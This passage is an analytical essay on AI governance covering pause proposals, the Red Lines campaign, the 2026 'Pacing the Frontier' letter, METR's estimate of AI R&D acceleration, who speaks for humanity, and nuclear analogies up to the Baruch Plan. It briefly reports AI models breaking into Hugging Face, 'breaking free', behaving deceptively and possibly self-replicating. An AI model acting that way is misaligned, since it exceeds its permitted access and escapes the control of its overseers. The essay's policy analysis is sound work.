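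A pause can also depend on an event instead of a date. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, points out that the early calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests for dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. Tying a pause to test results avoids the argument over whether "now" is the right moment, but it works only if the tests detect the danger in time and developers report the results.

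The Red Lines campaign, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, sets a deadline for governments to agree on prohibitions that no AI developer or user may breach, with robust enforcement. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, endorse no particular list, but their examples include bans on giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches and on systems that can replicate themselves without permission. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including former heads of state and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award.

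The organisers answer the question "Why 2026?" with evidence that the danger is growing: models that behave deceptively, companies' own higher ratings of the risk of biological misuse, and rapid progress in programming. This evidence supports acting soon, but it doesn't explain why December 2026 is safer than June 2027. The date seems to come from the diplomatic calendar, because the organisers' planned steps run from a summit in India in February through a UN meeting in Geneva in July to the General Assembly in the autumn. That is a sensible way to choose a target, but a target based on what diplomats can manage may be too late or needlessly early for the danger.

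The call asks for an agreement already in operation, but the same plan also contains a smaller goal, which is to open talks on a treaty. By the end of 2026, states would either start a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or issue a ministerial statement launching them. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in six months, at which the same six areas of unacceptable risk kept coming up. In September 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that discussion of AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for.

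"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, sets no deadline. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

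A launch-day copy of the letter's site, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By November there were 1,386, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many signatories were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause.

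Mowshowitz admires the wording because people who disagree about the danger, or about whether the time has come, can all accept it. Nate Soares of MIRI considers this a flaw. He objects to "may need" and to the opening words about realising AI's potential, which assume that AI is a good thing in need of a little care. He argues that engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse would not begin by praising the commutes it could offer. His criticism also applies to the title, because to "pace" a frontier is to adjust how fast it advances, which leaves aside whether it should advance at all.

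OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", almost the same words that the 2023 signatories had quoted against it. The letter also created an opening for policy proposals. Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. They had recently finished a long plan for international pacing, but they said they had spent only "the better part of a week" on the new ideas and hoped to have better-tested ones in a few months. A legislator in a hurry will take whatever proposals are available. In September the White House chose a different approach, an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president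 praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### What a year's wait costs

Whether to hurry depends partly on the expected losses from acting now and from waiting. Suppose a government can make a rule now or wait a year. If it waits, there is a chance *h* of a loss of 1,000 that the rule would have prevented. If it acts now, the rule's design errors will cause an expected loss 10 greater than if it had spent a year learning first. The expected loss from waiting is 1,000 × *h*, so acting now is better only if *h* is above 1 per cent.

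*h* is the chance that this one year's delay allows a disaster, which is much narrower than the chance that AI will ever cause one. Somebody could put the risk of catastrophe this century at 10 per cent and *h* at 0.1 per cent, because they expect dangerous systems only in the 2040s and think that governments could wait until next year to act and still control them. People who say the window is closing dispute that last point. If a year's delay would leave governments unable to prevent a disaster in 2040, the chance of that disaster counts towards *h*.

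The value of waiting is just as open to dispute. If lawmakers would learn enough in a year to avoid errors worth 50, *h* has to exceed 5 per cent. If they can amend the rule after a year and so recover 8 of the 10, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. If the rule would stop only half of such disasters, the original threshold doubles to 2 per cent. Lawmakers also learn little by waiting if nobody runs tests or publishes results in the meantime.

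"Pacing the Frontier" proposes using the time to prepare. Suppose that preparation costs 2 and halves the chance of the loss, because the government can step in quickly when it sees trouble. The expected costs are then as follows.

| Chance *h* of the loss | Wait | Prepare | Make the rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 3% | 30 | 17 | 10 |

On these invented numbers, preparing is the best course whenever *h* is between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent, so people with quite different estimates within that range can agree on it. Someone like Soares, who thinks the danger is far greater, will find preparing too weak a response, and someone who thinks *h* is close to zero will see no reason to prepare.

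### How fast AI is moving

The best public evidence on pace inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

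Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration is more tentative still. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

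If the central estimate is right, a law that takes two years to pass now has to cope with as much technical change as one that took four years before. This strengthens the case for starting early, and it also means that a rule written around this year's models will go out of date sooner, which makes design errors more damaging. But faster progress doesn't necessarily mean high risk. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, although METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The acceleration is a good reason to revise *h* upward, but the value of *h* can't be calculated from test scores.

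Forecasts differ even more than measurements. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and American adults largely the same questions. They found that 91 per cent of the staff but 39 per cent of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today.

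Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own job expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong in both groups. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about how fast AI will advance than about what will follow. Anthropic's staff see more of the technology and may know things that the public doesn't, but self-selection may also push their forecasts up, as it may with experts on AI risk. The survey can't separate these explanations. The public isn't especially sceptical either, since two in five people expect a Nobel-level discovery within four years.

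Expert forecasts do not easily settle the matter. The Red Lines organisers cite forecasts, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI might become able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, explaining why he signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that many experts think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is plausible within two years. "Plausible" could mean a probability of 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and in the example above the choice between waiting and acting can depend on a single percentage point.

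### Haste and democratic choice

Critics say that claims of urgency take decisions away from voters. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that people who treat superhuman AI as unavoidable push aside wider democratic debate and want experts to govern the technology. The Umbau essay similarly objects that President Biden invited the makers of the problem to define the solution when he asked the heads of AI companies in 2023 what was most needed to protect society.

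Stronger evidence came in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that the Trump administration spent two months restricting some frontier models and selectively releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Two Anthropic models were unavailable for several weeks. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that after the Hugging Face break-in, officials worked out safety measures with companies in secret, while lawmakers attacked the government's "ad-hoc" strategy. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is a weakness that others could exploit, but voters can't judge the rules if they aren't allowed to read them.

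The usual reply draws on a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads.

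The dilemma applies to people in a hurry too, since the commission could have acted with great urgency and regulated dust. But while legislators wait for better knowledge, companies rather than voters choose what to build, and each year more businesses come to depend on the results. The 2023 signatories made this point when they wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Delay protects democratic choice only if a legislature can still change course afterward.

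Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, that favours reporting duties, outside testing and rules that expire unless a legislature renews them. A government can adopt these quickly without settling the matter for good. A permanent ban, or a permanent agency with secret powers, is much harder to undo.

Companies hold much of the evidence about the pace of AI development, so legislators who want to know how little time is left have to take part of the answer on trust. Wolfe argued that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about pace without the information to do so, and he wanted companies to disclose more about how they train and use their models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying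 it could speed up other developers.

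## Speaking for humanity

The signatories of the 2023 letter objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions for everyone. The signatories were also unelected, as are most of the other people who speak about AI in humanity's name. They may still be right, but anyone who says "we", "humanity" or "the world" is also making claims about who is in danger, who caused the danger and who agrees with the speaker. Listeners can easily accept these claims without noticing them.

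### Who "we" are

In Indonesian, *kita* means "we" including the listener, and *kami* means "we" excluding the listener. English has one word for both, so an English speaker can shift between the two meanings. In "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies warned that AI's abilities might grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". "Our" could refer to everyone or to the people who build such systems. The employees added, correctly, that "the world lacks" the tools to pace development, although most of the world does not develop frontier AI.

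OpenAI's endorsement of the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, is a clearer case. The company wrote that AI might accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". It doesn't name who would cause the acceleration, and it leaves the world to control it. With the developers named, the sentence would read, "OpenAI and its competitors may develop AI so fast that somebody will have to slow them down."

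Universal words also enlarge the audience. A farmer in Kenya has more reason to care about a danger to humanity than about a dispute among Californian companies. Such words also make the speaker seem impartial. When Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on the US National Security Council, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, the 2025 call for a prohibition, he said he didn't want people to treat the debate as a struggle between "doomers and optimists", because advanced AI was "a common challenge for all of humanity", as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He then argued that nobody should release such AI until its developers know it cannot escape human control. That is one side's position in the debate, but presenting it as a concern of all humanity makes anyone who disputes it seem to be arguing against humanity.

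"Humanity" is an accurate name for the victims if AI caused human extinction, but not for the people who build AI. It is also little use as a name for the people who decide, since humanity has no procedure for making decisions. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in Noema, quotes a statement by scientists who met in Venice to discuss AI safety, in which they moved between these uses. They warned of catastrophe "for all of humanity", and then wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control advanced AI. If "we" means AI researchers, a reader can ask why some of them are building it anyway, but if it means everyone, there is no particular group to ask.

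### Four universal voices

Claims to speak for humanity can serve very different politics. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, uses them to argue for new international institutions. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses them to claim equal rights for all states. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, also backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer list of demands aimed at AI companies.

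| Text | Who speaks | Who endangers the others | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | 39 experts convened by the UN | Unchecked markets and a few powerful states and companies | Governments, with advice from experts and others |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | The Chinese government | States and companies that shut others out, and people who misuse AI | Sovereign states with equal rights |
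| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and public figures | Whoever develops superintelligence | Scientists and "the public" |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | A coalition led by Americans | AI companies and their executives | Voters, lawmakers and independent overseers |

The UN's advisers have the best claim to speak for the world. They came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The UN called them "capable of reflecting humanity's aspirations for AI" in a press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The advisers were more modest, stating that they served in a personal capacity and that their text represented a majority consensus.

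Some of them spoke for humanity again a week after the report appeared, when 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration, a call for an inclusive scientific understanding of AI. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* names James Manyika of Google among the members of both groups. Google is one of the few companies that could keep or break the declaration's closing promise that "together, we can ensure" that advanced AI "benefits all of humanity".

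The advisers did show which countries lack a voice. They counted the countries that had joined each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group. The method exaggerates the gap somewhat. One initiative was a statement by G7 ministers, so at most seven countries could have joined them all. The count also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. Still, it shows that rich countries have done much of this work in groups that most other countries don't belong to.

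The advisers also wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified", but none of their remedies would take a decision away from a company. They recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, help for poorer countries and a small UN office to coordinate this work. Governments would report serious AI incidents to one another voluntarily.

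China's foreign ministry also presents humanity as united. It calls the governance of AI "a common task faced by all countries in the world" and hopes to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", President Xi Jinping's formula for world order. A month earlier, China's State Council Information Office had published a white paper on that formula, *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), whose first chapter is called "Humanity at a Crossroads". A ministry spokesperson described the AI initiative as part of the effort to build this community, according to Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023).

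The ministry opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures". This is presumably aimed at the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The ministry wants all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and developing countries to have a greater say. It treats humanity mainly as a collection of states. It says anyone who supplies AI to another country must respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. This would protect a small country from a foreign company, but it wouldn't help a dissident whose own government uses AI to watch them.

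Another universal phrase, "global public good", often appears in accounts of China's position, although the ministry did not use it in the 2023 initiative. The Venice scientists applied it to AI safety, and the UN's advisers to pooled scientific knowledge. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can be shut out, like the light from a lighthouse. A method for controlling AI would qualify if its inventors published it. AI models often don't qualify, because their owners can refuse to sell access. The phrase therefore suits safety research, but it doesn't settle who should control AI.

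*AI's greatest risk* (2025), an essay in the Inquirer by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the debate is really about control. According to the scholar, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies look like essential partners in controlling that risk. European talk of ethics draws on Europe's experience as a regulator, and Chinese talk of public goods challenges Western dominance. The scholar deserves credit for treating China's language as strategic too, in an essay that the state-owned *China Daily* distributed. But the conclusion that AI risk is "constructed" goes too far, because the danger a government chooses to emphasize can suit its interests and still be real.

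The Statement on Superintelligence is much shorter. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025 and later reported almost 65,000 signatures. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed, so the claim to stand above party has some support. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk did not sign, as Harrison Dupré notes in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*. She also points out that the Statement does not mention the harm that existing chatbots and image generators already do.

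When the institute released the Statement, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK ..." The institute had polled only Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of humanity. In the poll, 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development, including people with no opinion.

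The Statement has a similar gap, because it requires the public's consent without specifying which public. If Americans came to approve of superintelligence and Indians did not, signatories could disagree about whether the prohibition should end. Even so, requiring consent gives people outside the laboratories a part in the decision, which requiring safety alone would not.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) divides humanity in two. In its opening sentence, companies race and humanity faces the consequences, as if the people who run the companies were not part of humanity. Its supporters want developers to be liable for defects, executives to face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm, and governments to prevent AI monopolies. Ekō, a campaign group that collects signatures for the declaration, more bluntly sets "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" against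 "we the people", the opening words of the American constitution.

Political scientists use the term populist for this pattern, which sets a united people against a small elite. It usefully identifies who builds the technology and who should pay for the damage. But the people are less united than the pattern requires, since they include chatbot users who would resent strict limits and workers whose pension funds own shares in AI companies. The evidence of unity is again American, a survey of 1,004 likely voters in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Eighty per cent preferred a future with humans in charge, children protected, strong privacy and accountable companies to one with fast progress and few rules. A voter who cared about only one of those protections had reason to choose the first future. The best-known endorsers are also mostly American, among them unions of teachers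 and actors and several evangelical leaders.

### Four letters and few shared names

A narrower "we" is easier to check. Pielemeier's comparison of four open letters from 2026, discussed earlier, also looked at who signed them and whom they addressed. "Pacing the Frontier" was a letter to the US government signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, published in October, had 84 signatories, mostly academics, civil society organisations and technical experts from the "global majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, who make up most of the world's population.

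The remaining letters concern outside testing of AI. More than 200 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out how companies should treat independent testers who work inside them. Researchers at two American think tanks wrote *Trust Needs Evidence*, which drew 141 signatures. Pielemeier is not a neutral judge of the four letters, because he directs the Global Network Initiative, which helps lead the project behind the human rights letter.

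He found that all four groups worried about pace and wanted independent oversight, and that three wanted shared standards. The employees and the human rights signatories both blame competition among companies and countries. The employees fear that it will stop anyone from slowing down, while the human rights signatories stress that it worsens existing inequalities and widens the gaps between countries' abilities to regulate.

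The employees make their request to one government, while the human rights signatories call on everyone involved to make "inclusive, coordinated, and rights-centered efforts". The second appeal is broader, but it is harder to say who has failed if nothing happens. The Evaluator Forum's signatories avoid that problem by making demands that a particular company can meet or refuse. For example, they say that AI companies must not own the organisations that evaluate them or make payment depend on the findings.

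Pielemeier reports that relatively few people signed more than one letter, and takes this as a sign of a serious lack of coordination. The overlap is small partly because "Pacing the Frontier" was a letter for employees of frontier companies, so most academics and campaigners could not have signed it. Someone could also agree with all four letters but have heard of only one. The small overlap is better evidence of separate social circles than of disagreement, which fits with Pielemeier's observation that the groups organised independently at about the same time. The totals also don't show whom the signatories represent, since the 1,386 work for a handful of companies and 84 people can't speak for most of the world.

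### A shared task or a political conflict

Critics object that speaking for all of humanity disguises conflict. If the problem is that "we" don't know how to control AI, then experts can fix it with more research. But people also disagree about who should own AI, who should profit from it and whose water should cool the data centres. Research can inform these disputes, but because one side's gain may be the other's loss, settling them requires bargaining or a vote.

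Treating AI as a technical task also excludes some options from consideration, because a plan for making giant models safe assumes that companies will keep building them. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* describes an alternative to today's industry that the activists and scholars Joana Varon, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Timnit Gebru want, in which communities develop small models for particular tasks and cooperatives pay data workers properly.

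Groups can agree on the phrase "red lines" and still disagree about what it should cover. The Red Lines campaign gives self-replicating systems and nuclear launches as examples. Participants at a 2026 meeting in Geneva also wanted red lines, but based on human rights law and "the knowledge of diverse and affected communities", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. They meant uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights and dignity, which need not involve an especially powerful model. The two lists could be combined, but diplomats with time for only one would have to choose whose fears to address first.

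The critics also complain that this language presents people in poorer countries as needing protection or help, while others write the rules. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* criticises a letter from Stanford whose signatories mostly belong to American and European institutions. It warns that new bodies created only in Washington and allied forums would "leave everyone else managing the consequences". Similarly, a 2024 United Nations human rights report found that technology companies deal more with civil society groups from the global North, and that groups from the South have limited access to the networks that try to hold AI companies to account.

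This is a good objection to who gets to speak, but it doesn't show that the dangers are local. If anyone can download a model that helps to make a pathogen, having had no part in building it doesn't make a Bolivian any safer. People can be in conflict over who profits from AI and still share an interest in avoiding an epidemic. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, acknowledge both. They reject the idea of "a race between a handful of countries or companies", and add that the environmental harm from data centres often falls hardest on the most vulnerable.

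Weaker states also use the universal "we", because if AI is everyone's problem, they can claim a say in governing it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* records that the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and both used the occasion to talk about unequal power, in interviews that Global Issues republished as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). El Salvador's Egriselda López said that "the AI divide is real", and Estonia's Rein Tammsaar said that frontier developers were concentrated in two countries and that developing countries feared they might never catch up.

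These diplomats speak for poorer countries, which are not just silent objects of other people's concern. Much of what they want is more AI, which is at odds with the view of it as mainly a menace.

A government's seat at the UN doesn't guarantee its citizens a voice there. Before the Geneva meeting, groups including Access Now and ARTICLE 19 asked for a stronger and more structured role in it, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue*. In July, campaigners used ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) to make a similar request about a new AI commission at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology.

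In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both states and AI companies. Citizens' assemblies usually consist of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who question experts and then deliberate. If organisers drew 1,000 members at random from the world's population, about 40 would be American and about 350 Indian or Chinese. That would come much closer to consulting humanity than a poll of American voters does. Someone would still have to pay for the assembly, choose the experts and word the question, and the governments and companies that control frontier AI would have to act on the answer.

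## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

People who speak about AI on behalf of humanity often compare it with nuclear weapons, an earlier technology that seemed able to end civilisation. The Statement on AI Risk mentions nuclear war only to show how serious the danger from AI is. Other people argue that because AI resembles nuclear technology, governments should control it in a similar way.

### What the comparison brings with it

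AI and nuclear technology can both do great good and great harm. Inspectors help to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and a speaker who argues by analogy infers that inspectors could limit dangerous AI too. This inference is sound only if inspection works because of the features the two technologies share, and it doesn't. AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons and still be impossible to inspect. Inspectors can catch a secret bomb programme largely because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make in usable form and give off radiation.

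Speakers who compare AI with nuclear weapons rarely spell out their argument. Mentioning the bomb is enough to suggest a threat (sudden mass death), the people and institutions involved (remorseful scientists, two superpowers and the United Nations) and a remedy (a treaty with inspectors). That set of actors fits AI badly because private companies develop much of the technology, whereas no private company owned the bomb in 1945.

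The best-known proposal borrowed from nuclear history is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and inspects nuclear sites. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. The new agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers used their models. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

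The real IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them, and it doesn't limit the American, Russian or Chinese arsenals. Altman and his colleagues proposed inspecting the leading AI projects, which is much more ambitious. They also rejected a ban on superintelligence, partly because it would need "something like a global surveillance regime". But an agency that inspects every large project has to be able to find them all, so a hidden laboratory that could evade a ban could evade inspection too. Their scheme is easier to enforce only because developers have less reason to hide from an inspector than from a ban.

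*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several other borrowed remedies. Some people want an international research effort modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly. Others want a government-led programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict non-members' access to supplies such as advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), adapted from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, rivals could sabotage one another's data centres, which would deter each from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

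These remedies range from shared control to national dominance, but all of them draw on the same history. O'Keefe named his plan after "Atoms for Peace", the speech President Eisenhower gave at the United Nations in December 1953. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) also opens with that speech, but argues that the United States needs clear federal rules to secure its leadership among rival great powers. The lesson a speaker draws depends largely on the year they start from. Someone who starts in 1942 sees a wartime race to win, someone who starts in 1946 sees a problem for the United Nations, and someone who starts in 1962 sees a matter of deterrence.

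### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then checked the reference lists for more. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that barely discussed a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

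She divided the 43 works among four problem areas. The works on the early years of a powerful technology are largely about secrecy. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Grace judged his success to be limited or ambiguous. Ord points out that Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be too close behind to give them time for it.

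In the second area, international security, Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with a model of a patent race. They found that investing in safety can increase the overall danger if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Writers in the third area, international institutions, often discuss the IAEA, but many doubt that governments could copy any single institution for AI.

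The last area is safety regulation within one country. Nuclear regulators make operators show that certain risks stay below a set limit, and the law sets out in advance who pays for an accident. Hatz finds the scholars in this area fairly optimistic that governments can adapt such rules to AI. This complicates the framing of AI as a global problem, because the nuclear precedent that seems easiest to reuse doesn't require a worldwide agreement.

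Critics of the analogy usually list the differences between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz's main finding is that scholars also use the comparison in ways that don't require the two to be closely alike. They draw on it for concepts, such as deterrence, that describe how rivals behave, and for warnings about policies that failed. The comparison also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, since anyone who proposes international control of AI can point out that serious statesmen once proposed the same for nuclear technology.

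This is a good defence of the comparison as a research tool, but Hatz's selection of works favours it. A scholar who studied the analogy and found nothing in it would probably not have written a paper that met her criteria. She also counts the discovery that a nuclear policy does not suit AI as a valuable lesson. By that standard the comparison can hardly fail, because any policy can serve as either a model or a warning. Recognising that a policy does not suit AI also depends mostly on knowledge of AI.

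A wider range of political ideas isn't always an improvement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, show that the early nuclear years also made it possible to discuss extreme violence. Several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist, called on the United States to threaten war. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot wanted the United States to threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy.

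### The Baruch Plan

Eliot wanted to impose the international control set out in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States proposed it when it was the only country with atomic bombs, so the plan is the closest thing to a historical test of a global solution proposed by the country in the lead.

The plan began as a report for the State Department, which J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants completed in March 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the consultants assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. They therefore wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a national government would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was secretly making bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

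President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept most of the report but insisted on punishment for violators. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the consultants had left out enforcement because they didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch also wanted to abolish the great powers' veto over punishment and to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry.

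*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch's speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, used much of the language that people now use about AI. He addressed the delegates as "My Fellow Citizens of the World", told them they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction", and warned, "To delay may be to die." He offered that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the existing ones and share the knowledge of how to produce atomic energy, but only after an adequate system of control was working.

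The Soviet Union objected to that order of events. An early step was a survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources while the Americans went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's own cabinet, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only "two cards": American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The plan required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have left after the survey having given up very little.

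Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a treaty that would require states to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of its taking effect and to punish violators under their own laws. The veto would remain. His plan was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

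On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss (1946), in a dispatch collected in *1946*, called the result "a historic agreement on major principles". But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

### Why it failed

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, instead blames the plan's failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when humanity would benefit. On the first explanation, the leading country should make its own sacrifices earlier,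 while on the second, negotiators should ask every country for less.

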